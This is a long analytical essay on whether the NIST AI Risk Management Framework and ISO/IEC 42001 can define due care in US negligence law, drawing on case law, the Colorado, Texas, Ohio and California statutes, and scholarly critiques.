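# Can the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 Serve as Legal Benchmarks?

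## What do the two standards ask for, and what must a legal benchmark do?

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) and ISO/IEC 42001 are general guides to managing the risks of artificial intelligence inside an organization. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement and standards, released the AI RMF in January 2023. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write technical standards for worldwide use, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. Both documents are voluntary, and neither specifies how safe, accurate or fair an AI system has to be.

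When an AI system injures someone, a US court will often have to decide whether the company behind it was careful enough, and a judge or jury without technical training needs a benchmark for that decision. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, reports that US agencies and procurement offices increasingly treat the NIST AI RMF as an expected baseline. Colorado's legislature named both the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 in an AI statute that it has since replaced. Whether either document can serve as a legal benchmark depends on what it contains and on what negligence law requires.

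### The AI RMF

Congress called for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST wrote it with much outside help, including three workshops and public comment on two drafts. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes it as "non-sector-specific", so a hospital, a bank and a software startup all work from the same text.

The first part of the framework covers risk and trustworthiness. NIST looks for seven characteristics in a trustworthy AI system:

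- validity and reliability
- safety
- security and resilience
- accountability and transparency
- explainability and interpretability
- protection of privacy
- fairness, which includes keeping harmful bias under control

NIST attaches no passing score to any of the seven.

The second part, the Core, groups what an organization should do into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Suppose a gym chain wants a chatbot to write exercise plans for its members. Under Govern, it adopts policies, trains staff and makes senior executives responsible for decisions about the chatbot's risks. Under Map, it writes down what the chatbot is for, who will use it and what could go wrong, such as a punishing plan for a member with a heart condition, and then makes an initial decision on whether to go ahead. Under Measure, it tests the chatbot for the dangers it has identified, before launch and regularly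 afterwards. Under Manage, it acts on the results, perhaps by restricting the chatbot or withdrawing it. Govern applies throughout the other three, and NIST expects organizations to repeat the cycle for as long as the system is in use.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides each function into categories and subcategories, with nineteen subcategories under Govern and eighteen under Map. Most subcategories describe a finished state. Map 1.5 reads, in full: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." Under Measure 2.11, fairness and bias "are evaluated and results are documented". Measure 2.6 is more demanding because it calls for a demonstration that the system is safe and that "its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance".

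The tolerance in Measure 2.6 is the one the organization chose under Map 1.5, so the measure doesn't set a safety threshold of its own. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Organizations should follow whatever limits their law or sector already has and, where there are none, define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves. However, if severe harms are actually occurring or catastrophic risks are present, NIST says development and deployment should stop until the organization can manage the risk.

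Users also have a lot of freedom in how much of the Core they apply. NIST notes that the actions "do not constitute a checklist", and some organizations may pick only certain categories. An organization may leave a risk unmeasured if it documents the gap.

On July 26, 2024, NIST added a companion to the framework, the Generative AI Profile, for systems that produce text, images and other content. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page presents the profile as a way to identify the "unique risks posed by generative AI" and choose actions against them. Dhiman counts twelve risk areas and more than two hundred suggested actions, each tied to one of the four functions. One of the twelve is confabulation, NIST's word for false content that a model states with confidence. The profile therefore gives the gym chain a much more concrete list of things to look for than the Core does, though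 its actions are still suggestions.

### A text under revision

NIST is now revising AI RMF 1.0 because the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) directed it to remove references to "misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". *Trump's Plan for AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points out that the AI RMF does not specifically mention misinformation. However, Govern 3 gives priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes", and Map 1.2 calls for teams that reflect demographic diversity. Measure 2.12, on environmental impact and sustainability, may also be at risk, although it does not contain the word "climate".

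The instruction, read literally, would change a few subcategories and leave the four functions alone. NIST could go further, but it has said little about its plans. In slides for an advisory committee on March 27, NIST (2026) listed a "Revised NIST AI RMF" among future work but gave no date for it. NIST appears not to have released a public draft by early December 2026. It did release a concept note on April 7 for another companion profile, on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure.

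An executive order of September 29, 2026 directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and NIST is updating its communications to match. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), which the agency renamed and last modified a day after the order, still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. The lawyer Jennifer Dickey says in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. For legal purposes, the framework's revision matters more than the renaming, because a legislature or court that adopts "the AI RMF" as a benchmark has to settle which version it means.

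### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organization uses to direct its work with AI. It has the same basic structure as ISO 9001, on quality, and ISO/IEC 27001, on information security. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) is considering the same text for adoption in Europe and has reproduced it in a draft, *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*.

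The requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 are in clauses 4 to 10. Clause 4 requires the organization to determine its circumstances, its role (developer, provider or user of AI), the scope of its management system, and whether climate change is a relevant issue. NIST has orders to remove climate change from the AI RMF. Clause 5 requires top management to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Clause 6 covers planning, clause 7 resources and competence, and clause 8 day-to-day operation. Clause 9 requires monitoring, internal audits and management reviews, and clause 10 requires the organization to correct the problems they reveal.

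Clause 6 matters most for a court because it governs how an organization decides which risks to accept. The organization first sets criteria for "distinguishing acceptable from non-acceptable risks". It then identifies its AI risks and assesses how each would affect the organization, individuals and societies if it occurred. Where applicable, it also estimates a realistic likelihood. It compares the results with its own criteria and ranks the risks for treatment, which means choosing what to do about each risk and which controls (measures that keep a risk in check or change it) are needed. Management must approve the treatment plan and formally accept any remaining risk.

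ISO/IEC 42001 also calls for a separate AI system impact assessment, a documented process for identifying, evaluating and addressing effects on individuals, groups and societies. Its results can feed into the risk assessment. A separate assessment is useful because ISO and IEC define risk very broadly, as the "effect of uncertainty", and the risk assessment looks for risks that help or hinder the organization's own AI objectives. A firm could read that as covering only its own interests, but the impact assessment makes it consider the people its AI system affects.

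Annex A lists reference controls, thirty-eight under nine objectives by Dhiman's count, including controls on setting an AI policy and allocating roles. The organization does not have to adopt all of them. It works out which controls it needs to address its risks, compares them with the annex to check that it has left out nothing necessary, and adds its own controls if the annex falls short.

The organization records the outcome in a Statement of Applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. If the gym chain licensed a finished chatbot and built no models, it could exclude controls on AI development for that reason. Under the CEN text, an organization can exclude a control because it has found that its risks do not make the control necessary, or because no outside rule requires it. The statement must also reflect every risk the organization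 has identified and the controls against it. This may be the most interesting document in the file for a lawyer, because it shows which safeguards a company considered and why it did not adopt some of them.

### How the documents differ

The two standards have much in common. NIST borrowed part of its definition of risk from an earlier ISO standard, and a note in ISO/IEC 42001 refers readers to the AI RMF for a description of roles in the AI life cycle. They differ, however, in legal form.

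| | AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Author | NIST, with public comment | ISO and IEC, through a joint subcommittee on AI |
| Form | Four functions with categories and subcategories | Clauses 4 to 10, plus the controls in Annex A |
| Words of obligation | Suggestions, from which users may choose | "Shall", for any organization that claims to conform |
| Who sets the acceptable risk | The organization | The organization |
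| Proof of compliance | No certification scheme; the organization's own records | Optional certificate from an outside body, typically for three years |
| Access | Free online | Copyrighted text, for sale |

In ISO/IEC 42001, "shall" distinguishes what an organization must do to claim conformity from what the standard only recommends. The AI RMF makes no such distinction. The word creates no legal duty by itself, so a company does not break the law merely by ignoring ISO/IEC 42001.

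Both documents are process-based standards, which set out steps to take and record without fixing the result. An outcome-based standard fixes the result and leaves the method open. For example, a rule could require that the gym's chatbot produce an unsafe plan no more than once in 100,000 requests, and the chain could choose how to meet that limit. The AI RMF leaves both the method and the result open. Dhiman describes it as "outcome-based rather than prescriptive", but means only that NIST leaves the choice of method open. NIST also calls the contents of its Core "outcomes", but one of these, a documented risk tolerance, is achieved once the tolerance has been written down.

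NIST's more recent work on testing takes a similar approach. The American National Standards Institute's notice *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes an August 2026 draft that gives organizations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations instead of one-size-fits-all tests.

### Negligence and due care

Negligence is the part of US civil law that deals with harm done through carelessness. The injured person generally has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them actual harm. Voluntary standards are relevant mainly to breach. A defendant breaches the duty, even with good intentions, by taking less care than a reasonable person or firm would have taken in the circumstances. That level of care is called due care or reasonable care.

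The best-known attempt to make the test precise comes from a shipping case, *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge had broken loose and sunk in New York Harbor while its attendant was away, and Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner was at fault for leaving it unattended. Hand reasoned that the answer turned on three quantities: the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of harm without it (P) and the size of the loss if harm occurred (L). A precaution is due when

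B < P × L

Suppose an outside safety test of the chatbot would cost the gym chain $60,000. Without the test, there is a 2% chance that unsafe plans will injure members, at a total cost of $5 million, so the expected loss is 0.02 × $5 million, or $100,000. If the test would remove the danger entirely, a chain that skips it is negligent, because the test costs less than the loss it would avert. If the test would catch only half of the unsafe plans, it would avert $50,000 of expected loss, less than it costs, and the chain could reasonably skip it. Real cases seldom come with such figures, and juries are usually asked what a reasonable person would have done instead of being given the formula, but it is still a good guide to what they have to weigh.

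An organization that follows either document will have written down much of what the formula needs. NIST defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, which is close to P times L, and Map 5.1 asks the organization to record both for each impact it identifies. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a similar analysis. The documents provide less of a basis for estimating B, and NIST expects businesses, governments, academics and civil society to keep debating how to trade off harm against cost.

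NIST's framework and negligence law have a deeper mismatch over whose risk counts. NIST defines risk tolerance as an organization's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. In a negligence case, someone other than the defendant usually bore the risk, and the defendant's tolerance for it does not determine liability. The gym chain might record a high tolerance for injuries, stay within it, satisfy that part of Measure 2.6, and still lose in court because a $60,000 test would have prevented $100,000 of expected harm to its members. The members could also use the chain's own records to help show that it had foreseen the danger.

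### What a court needs from a benchmark

A written standard can spare a court some of this weighing, but only if the court can tell who has complied. That is fairly easy with a numerical limit, and it can be just as easy with a process-based rule, such as a requirement to report incidents within 72 hours. It is harder when the defendant decides what a requirement contains, and critics of both documents say that they have too many requirements of this kind.

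Compliance also has to bear on the harm in the case. A company might run an exemplary management system that did not cover the product that injured the claimant. ISO/IEC 42001 lets the organization set the boundaries of its own system, and *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, published by the AIQI Consortium, an industry group, confirms that a single department can count as the "organization". Even inside those boundaries, a record of careful work on privacy does little to show whether the gym tested its exercise plans for danger to the heart.

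Finally, a legal benchmark needs people competent to judge whether it has been met. In a US trial, these are usually expert witnesses for each side, though a regulator or outside auditor may have examined the company earlier. Certification bodies audit organizations against ISO/IEC 42001, but the AI RMF has no such bodies. Experts can apply a benchmark consistently only if they broadly agree on how to measure what is in dispute, and NIST concedes a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods" for AI risk. Two qualified witnesses could therefore examine the same chatbot under the same framework and reach opposite conclusions about whether the gym chain had done enough.

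## How do courts and statutes use voluntary standards to judge care?

Long before AI, US courts worked out how to treat voluntary safety standards. In a negligence case, either side can usually show the jury a relevant standard, and the jury can decide that due care required more or less than the standard does. Legislatures can give a standard more weight, and a few have done so for the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, but their laws protect companies less than some summaries suggest.

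### Custom and guidelines as evidence

The leading case on industry custom is the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), which Learned Hand decided fifteen years before his formula in *Carroll Towing*. Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a gale sank the barges. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed weather reports that would have sent them to shelter. Hardly any tug company supplied radios at the time. Hand accepted that reasonable prudence usually matches common practice, but he held the tugs' owner liable anyway because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He wrote that courts have the last word on what care requires, and that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

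The same reasoning would apply to the gym chain and its exercise chatbot. If no gym in the country tested its chatbot for dangerous advice, the chain could say so in court and still lose.

The AI RMF is a federal agency's recommendation, while custom is what firms in a trade actually do. To present the framework as evidence of custom, a lawyer would have to prove that comparable companies follow it. However, courts also admit advisory guidelines without such proof.

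In *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five* (2002), a nine-year-old girl had slipped on a metal monkey-bar device at school and broken her leg. The trial judge kept national playground-safety guidelines from the jury, which found for the school district. An appeals court ordered a new trial, and the South Carolina Supreme Court agreed. It explained that judges admit evidence of industry safety standards because it illustrates prevailing practice, "not because it has the force of law" (quoted in Church Law & Tax's *Personal Injuries on Church Property and During Church Activities*). On that reasoning, a claimant's expert could quote the AI RMF at trial even if the company being sued had never adopted it.

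In *Cook v. Royal Caribbean Cruises, Ltd* (Southern District of Florida, 2012), a passenger who broke her hip where a ship's walkway changed level relied on national and international codes and guidelines for walkways. Royal Caribbean asked the judge to exclude them, arguing that they were not mandatory and did not always suit ships. The judge granted the request only in part, applying the rule that advisory guidelines, "while not conclusive, are admissible as bearing on the standard of care".

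### Has a court relied on the AI RMF?

Rafal Fryc writes in *Incentives or Obligations?*, a post for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, that courts already rely on the AI RMF and similar frameworks to decide what due care requires. The post's notes do not support this. All but one of the cases they cite predate NIST's release of the AI RMF in January 2023. Fryc cites the exception, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a 2025 ruling, only to show that claimants are treating chatbots as defective products. Later in the post, Fryc writes more cautiously that courts "can" use such frameworks as evidence.

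That weaker claim is sound because *Elledge* and *Cook* give a judge good grounds to admit the AI RMF in a negligence case if it bears on the harm. The injured gym member's expert might testify that NIST recommends testing for the dangers an organization has identified, and that the chain had identified heart conditions as a danger but never tested for them. The chain's expert might respond with the chain's test records. The jury would weigh both accounts, and neither compliance nor non-compliance would settle the case. So the AI RMF can serve as evidence of due care without a new statute, but nothing Fryc cites shows a court using it to define due care.

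### Product liability and punitive damages

Standards can matter less when a claimant sues over a defective product. Under strict liability, a manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defect, no matter how careful the manufacturer was. Fryc expects AI to fall under this rule but acknowledges that this is not yet established.

Pennsylvania is one of a minority of states that keep industry standards out of such cases. In *Sullivan v. Werner Co.* (2021), a man fell through the platform of a mobile scaffold, and the manufacturer wanted to show the jury that its design met industry and federal standards. The trial judge excluded that evidence, and both an appeals court and, in 2023, the state's Supreme Court upheld the decision. The courts reasoned that compliance bears on how reasonably the manufacturer behaved rather than on the scaffold itself, which the jury had to judge.

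Most states do admit the evidence. Fryc goes further, saying that following NIST or ISO standards "can prove dispositive in most strict liability cases". That seems too strong, because the authority in the notes supports only admissibility. The AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 would also be weaker evidence here than a scaffold standard, because they mostly describe the company that makes or uses the AI, while a scaffold standard describes the product itself. Proof that executives approved a risk policy does not show that the chatbot's exercise plans were safe.

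Punitive damages are awarded on top of compensation to punish especially bad conduct. Following industry standards tends to help a defendant because it suggests good faith, but not if the defendant knew of a danger and did nothing about it. In *Flax v. DaimlerChrysler* (2008), a baby died when the front seat of a minivan collapsed backward onto him in a rear-end collision. The company pointed out that its seats were much like other manufacturers'. The Tennessee Supreme Court still reinstated more than $13 million in punitive damages because there was evidence that the company had known of the danger and had neither fixed it nor warned its customers.

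The gym chain could therefore face punitive damages as well as a finding of negligence if its own risk records showed that it knew its chatbot gave heart patients very strenuous workout plans and launched it unchanged.

### The cybersecurity model: Ohio

A legislature can change these rules by deciding in advance what compliance is worth. The four statutes below do so in very different ways.

| Statute | What following a standard does | Claims affected | Status |
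|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio Data Protection Act (2018) | Supplies an affirmative defense | Private tort claims over data breaches | In force |
| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | Counts toward a duty, and toward a defense after a cure | The attorney general's only | Replaced in May 2026, before its start date |
| Texas Chapter 552 (2025) | Lets a company rely on its internal review for a defense | The attorney general's only | In force since January 2026 |
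| California SB 53 (2025) | Nothing directly; developers publish how they use standards | None directly | In force since January 2026 |

Ohio's act is the most favorable to companies. A business has an affirmative defense to tort claims that poor security caused a data breach if it had a written cybersecurity program and complied with it. The program must "reasonably conform" to a recognized framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework or the ISO/IEC 27000 family. Its proper scale depends on factors including the size of the business, the sensitivity of its data, and the cost of security tools. When a framework is revised, businesses have a year to conform to the new version. A similar rule would be useful for the AI RMF, which NIST is now revising.

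A business can use the defense against the people whose data was stolen as well as against a regulator. In effect, Ohio decided that a business with a conforming program has taken enough care, even if a jury applying *The T.J. Hooper* would have required more. The business must still prove that its program conformed, and the two sides' experts may well disagree about that. It is unclear whether any court has ruled on the defense, so we can learn more from Ohio about how a legislature can write such a rule than about how the rule works in practice.

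### Colorado: a duty and a defense

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required developers and deployers (those who use the systems) to take reasonable care against foreseeable discrimination by AI. It applied to AI systems that play a substantial part in "consequential decisions", such as those on jobs, loans and housing. The act would have covered software that the gym chain used to screen job applicants, but not the chain's exercise plans.

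Deployers also had to run a risk management program, with an exception for some small firms. The program had to be "reasonable considering" the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognized framework, along with the deployer's size, the nature of its systems and the data involved. Fryc says the program had to align with one of these frameworks, which is stricter than the text. A deployer that met all its duties under the relevant section, including annual impact assessments and notices to consumers, gained a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care. A program based on the AI RMF would therefore not have earned the presumption by itself.

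The separate affirmative defense was harder to obtain than commonly thought. The company had to discover the violation through feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing or an internal review, and then cure it. It also had to be "otherwise in compliance" with a framework. The first option joined the latest version of the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 with "and", whereas the rule on risk programs joined them with "or". A company that followed only one of them would have had to argue that this framework qualified under the next option, which covered other recognized frameworks at least as strict as the act.

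The presumption and the defense applied only in enforcement actions by the attorney general. The act created no right for individuals to sue and did not change their existing claims. A rejected job applicant suing under an anti-discrimination law would therefore not have faced either.

### Why Colorado dropped the standards

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that when Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 act, he called it a "complex compliance regime" and asked for amendments. Industry also pressed for amendments. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the act in federal court. The US Justice Department then moved to join the case, and the state's attorney general agreed to hold off on enforcing the act.

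On May 14, 2026, Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), most of which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new act mentions neither standard. It imposes no duty of reasonable care, requires no risk program or impact assessment, and provides no defense for following a framework. Instead, companies must tell people when automated technology materially influences an important decision about them. If the outcome is adverse, they must explain the technology's role within thirty days. On request, they must also let the person correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, provide human review. The act also states that complying with it is not a defense under any other law.

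The new bill passed 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, but some supporters were unhappy with it. In Colorado Newsline's *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026), Senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both acts, blames spending by technology companies and describes the new bill as "whittled down to no testing, no requirements". State Representative Javier Mabrey voted for it but complained that it did "nowhere near enough" and wanted consumers to be able to sue, The Colorado Sun (2026) reported. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the privacy group EPIC regretted the loss of "important safety and testing requirements".

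The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists no witness against the bill at its Senate committee hearing on May 5. Labor groups, some business groups, Consumer Reports and the research institute Data & Society asked for amendments. A coalition of labor and consumer organizations called the bill "a good first step".

These arguments concerned the burden on companies, consumer protection and the constitutionality of the 2024 act, so the repeal is weak evidence about the quality of the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001. It does show that a benchmark attached to a contested duty can easily be lost.

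Lawyers disagree about how much the loss of the defenses matters to companies. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, in *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026), considers the defenses less necessary now because the remaining duties are clearer. That is plausible, since a company can check whether it sent a notice more easily than whether it took reasonable care. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) predicts that companies will keep using AI frameworks anyway. The new act divides fault for discrimination between developers and deployers and stops them from shifting it by contract, so each has a reason to keep evidence of its own care. If Goodwin is right, the standards will still matter in Colorado, but as ordinary evidence rather than as a statutory defense.

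### Texas: a narrower defense than it looks

The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), Chapter 552 of the state's Business and Commerce Code, is narrower than common descriptions of it suggest. Fryc, among others, describes Texas as giving a defense to companies that follow the AI RMF.

Most of the chapter's prohibitions on how private companies use AI depend on intent. For example, a company may not deploy AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. An exercise plan that is merely careless would not violate either rule.

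Section 552.105(c) creates a rebuttable presumption, without conditions, that a person "used reasonable care as required under this chapter". A company that has never used the AI RMF therefore gets the same presumption as one that has followed it for years. The wording is odd because the chapter doesn't set out a general duty of reasonable care anywhere else.

The standard comes in at section 552.105(e), which says when a defendant "may not be found liable". One ground is that someone else used the system in a prohibited way. The other is that the defendant discovered the violation by one of four routes:

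- feedback from a developer, deployer or other person
- testing, including adversarial testing
- following guidelines from state agencies
- an internal review process, if the defendant substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognized AI risk framework

Compliance with a framework matters only on the last route, internal review. If the gym chain's hiring software violated the chapter and an outside tester found the problem, the chain could invoke the defense without following any framework. If an internal review found it, the chain would also have to show substantial compliance with a framework. If a journalist exposed it first, even perfect compliance with the AI RMF would not be enough to qualify the chain for the internal-review route.

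The text names the Generative AI Profile, not the AI RMF itself, but the AI RMF would very likely qualify as another recognized framework. ISO/IEC 42001 probably would too, if a court accepts a management-system standard as a risk framework.

The defense covers only actions under section 552.105, which the attorney general brings to collect civil penalties or obtain an injunction. Penalties range from $10,000 for a curable violation to $200,000 for an uncurable one, with up to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation. The attorney general must give a company sixty days' notice before suing, and cannot sue if the company cures the violation and documents the cure in that time. The chapter gives individuals no right to sue, so Texas is not a model for protecting companies from injured customers.

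### California: disclosure only

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework. Fryc explains that they must disclose whether and how far they incorporate "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The requirement does not name a standard or give developers a presumption or defense for following one. It could still matter in a negligence case, because if a developer says publicly that it follows the AI RMF, a claimant can compare that statement with what the developer did. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires developers to describe how they handle outside standards.

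These laws allow federal standards to replace some state duties. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes clauses in the California and New York laws, and in a newer Illinois law, that let a state agency recognize federal laws, regulations or guidance. A developer can then choose to meet the matching state duty by following the recognized federal standard, but it violates state law if it makes that choice and fails to follow the standard. The California and New York clauses cover only reports of critical safety incidents, while the Illinois law also covers safety frameworks and independent audits.

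The AI RMF is federal guidance, but it seems unlikely to qualify, because the federal rule generally has to impose requirements at least equivalent to the state's, and NIST's framework imposes none.

### The 2026 safe-harbor bills

Several bills would have gone further than Colorado or Texas. Fryc surveyed them while they were pending and Colorado's replacement act was still a proposal, so they are evidence of what some legislators wanted, not of what the law requires.

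Maryland HB 712, Vermont H 792 and Illinois SB 3502 proposed a safe harbor from product liability suits. To qualify, a developer would have to test and audit its system in line with industry best practices and send the attorney general a data sheet on the system's uses, training data, known risks and test results. A deployer would need only a risk management framework that incorporated outside standards. Fryc groups these bills with the Texas law, but they would protect companies in product liability suits, which the Texas defense does not cover.

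Washington HB 2157 would presume that a developer or deployer conformed with the bill if it followed the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001. It would also give deployers a rebuttable presumption based on those standards or another of similar rigor. Whether a law provides a safe harbor or a rebuttable presumption could decide a case. If the gym chain qualified for a complete safe harbor, an injured member's claim would fail even with proof that a $60,000 test would have prevented the injury. Under a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, the member could use that proof to overcome the presumption and win.

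Safe harbors drew little support when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency, asked for comments on AI accountability. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) reports that only a small minority of commenters addressed them, and some of those commenters doubted that companies should have a safe harbor for harm connected with their AI systems. Commenters were more enthusiastic about protecting researchers who evaluate AI systems.

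The bills also differ on who chooses the qualifying standards. New York S 1169 named the AI RMF and let the attorney general designate other frameworks. Most of the other bills left the question open, according to Fryc. A judge might then have to decide, after someone had been hurt, whether the framework a company had picked was rigorous enough to qualify.

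## Are the two standards specific enough to define due care?

A standard can define due care only if a court can tell which companies follow it. In *NIST's Software Un-Standards* (2025), law professor Bryan Choi argues that nobody can tell which companies follow NIST's frameworks, and calls it "quite nonsensical" to use them as a threshold for legal liability.

### Why almost nobody can fail

Choi's argument starts with the discretion that the AI RMF gives organizations. The framework directs them to measure their AI risks but leaves the choice of metrics and "precise threshold values" to human judgment. Organizations also choose their own precautions. NIST's older Cybersecurity Framework, from 2014, shows how much discretion this approach can allow. Under one item, newly found vulnerabilities should be "mitigated or documented as accepted risks". For the details, NIST refers companies to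 a catalog of controls, under which they monitor "organization-defined metrics" and fix flaws within "organization-defined response times". A company that documents a one-year deadline for repairing a serious flaw therefore follows the item as faithfully as one that sets a one-week deadline.

Choi argues that any company can call itself an adopter of the frameworks without changing how it works, because "wrong answers are vanishingly rare". In most cases, it will only have produced documents that justify what it was already doing. Compliance can't prove due care, since careless companies can comply too. Choi also doubts that non-compliance proves carelessness, because there is no clear evidence that companies that ignore the frameworks have worse outcomes.

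Suppose the gym chain screens job applicants with software that passes 60% of the men and 42% of the women. The ratio of the two rates is

0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70

Before the test, the chain had set and documented a lowest acceptable ratio of 0.65. It has determined its risk tolerance, evaluated the software for bias and recorded a result within the tolerance, so it can claim to have followed the AI RMF on this point. A rival chain that gets the same result from the same software, but has set its tolerance at 0.80, has to change the software, restrict it or stop using it. Only the rival has a problem under the framework, although women have the same chance of passing at both chains. A fixed legal threshold of 0.80 would flag the software at both.

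A rejected applicant could argue that 0.65 was not the "reasonable" tolerance NIST asks for. But the court would then have to decide what ratio a reasonable employer would accept, which is the question it had hoped the framework would answer.

The chain would be in much the same position under ISO/IEC 42001. The standard's impact assessment would give the applicant's lawyer more documentation to review, but it would not establish for the court whether 0.65 was acceptable.

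In 2023, Charlotte Tschider, a legal scholar whom Choi cites, similarly observed that flexible cybersecurity standards such as NIST's create "great difficulty" for courts deciding whether a company's security practices were reasonable. In the hiring case, both sides' experts could agree that the chain had followed every step and still disagree about the number.

Choi's argument is very strong against treating compliance as proof of due care, but weaker against treating non-compliance as evidence of carelessness. If the chain had never tested its software for bias and had recorded no reason for the gap, it would have failed even the AI RMF. A claimant in a negligence case also doesn't need to show that companies that ignore the framework do worse on average, only that the defendant's carelessness harmed her. The AI RMF can help her identify the missing precaution even if nobody has measured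 the framework's average effect.

### Why NIST gave up firmer standards

NIST once tried to write firmer rules for software. The Brooks Act of 1965 instructed it to develop uniform standards for federal computing. In 1972 it adopted COBOL as the first federal programming language, and by 1980 it was telling agencies to use only languages it had approved. Programmers preferred newer languages such as C, which NIST did not approve until 1991, and agencies often ignored the rule.

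NIST had even less success with standards for the whole process of developing software. In 1976 it issued detailed instructions on documentation. The more common view at a workshop six years later was that documentation was not suited to standardization and that following the instructions had not produced useful results. A 1983 standard recommended that developers write a detailed testing plan at the start of a project, well before coding. Projects that planned everything first typically ran late and over budget, while commercial vendors ignored the government's standards and sold better software for less. The 1983 standard was also vague about what a plan should contain. It listed considerations such as budget, schedule and project size, and left developers to weigh them.

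In 1995 Congress directed federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies, and NIST withdrew nearly all of its software standards outside encryption and information security. Presidents turned to NIST again from 2013 onward, first for cybersecurity and later for AI, and it produced voluntary frameworks. Choi thinks the most important reason is that experts have never agreed on the best way to develop software, so NIST had no consensus to write down. Neither deference to industry nor a wish to avoid stifling innovation is a sufficient explanation, in Choi's view.

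Encryption was the exception. NIST published an encryption standard in 1977 and, after an open competition, a successor in 2001. Both came into wide use. An encryption algorithm performs a single mathematical function, so NIST could compare the strength of the candidates and check whether a product had implemented the chosen algorithm correctly.

Choi concedes that AI may suit firm standards better than other software does, because AI's core methods are highly mathematical and a few companies lead the field. That seems right for some measurements, such as how often a model answers a fixed set of questions wrongly. The argument is less helpful for the hiring software, because anyone can calculate the ratio of 0.70 and the dispute is about whether an employer should accept it. NIST's August 2026 draft on evaluation doesn't point toward fixed tests either.

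### Do the frameworks agree on enough?

Some scholars trust the frameworks more because they overlap so much. William McGeveran wrote in 2019 that the "peaceful coexistence" of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and independent industry standards shows broad agreement among experts on the core of the duty to keep data secure. Scott Shackelford, Anne Boustead and Christos Makridis found in 2023 that state laws seemed to be converging on some combination of NIST's framework and a list of twenty security controls from the Center for Internet Security. Choi cites both articles. If these scholars are right, a court can look for what the leading documents have in common instead of relying on one flexible document.

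This reply works well for cybersecurity, where the common ground includes particular controls. The AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 mostly share steps, such as assigning responsibility, identifying who might be harmed, testing, and keeping records. A court could reasonably criticize a company for skipping one of these steps, but the overlap does not establish how good the test results have to be.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues from the tugboat case, *The T.J. Hooper*, that the AI RMF already has potential legal weight. It also describes many leading AI developers as too secretive about testing and governance for outsiders to verify their safety claims. By the paper's reasoning, a developer could not excuse its poor records by showing that its competitors' records were no better.

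Choi could accept all of this, because a document can be useful evidence without being precise enough to settle a case. Kierans and colleagues themselves propose six changes to strengthen the NIST framework, based on the nuclear industry's experience. For example, NIST would add guidance on avoiding the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts that preceded the Fukushima disaster, and would require organizations to document how they traded off risks and why. They suggest that a federal body could certify companies that adopt these practices, and that a cap on liability could encourage companies to take part. Better records would help a court see what the gym chain knew when it chose 0.65, but none of the six changes would limit how much risk the chain could accept.

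### The trouble with fixed results

Outcome-based rules, in which lawmakers fix the required result, also have problems. Cary Coglianese's 2017 article *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, which Choi also cites, warns that such rules can miss their underlying goal, cause tunnel vision and encourage people to game them.

The hiring threshold has all of these weaknesses. The gym chain could raise the ratio of women's to men's pass rates to 0.80 by cutting the men's rate from 60% to 52.5%, without passing any more women. It could also focus on that ratio and overlook how the software treats disabled applicants.

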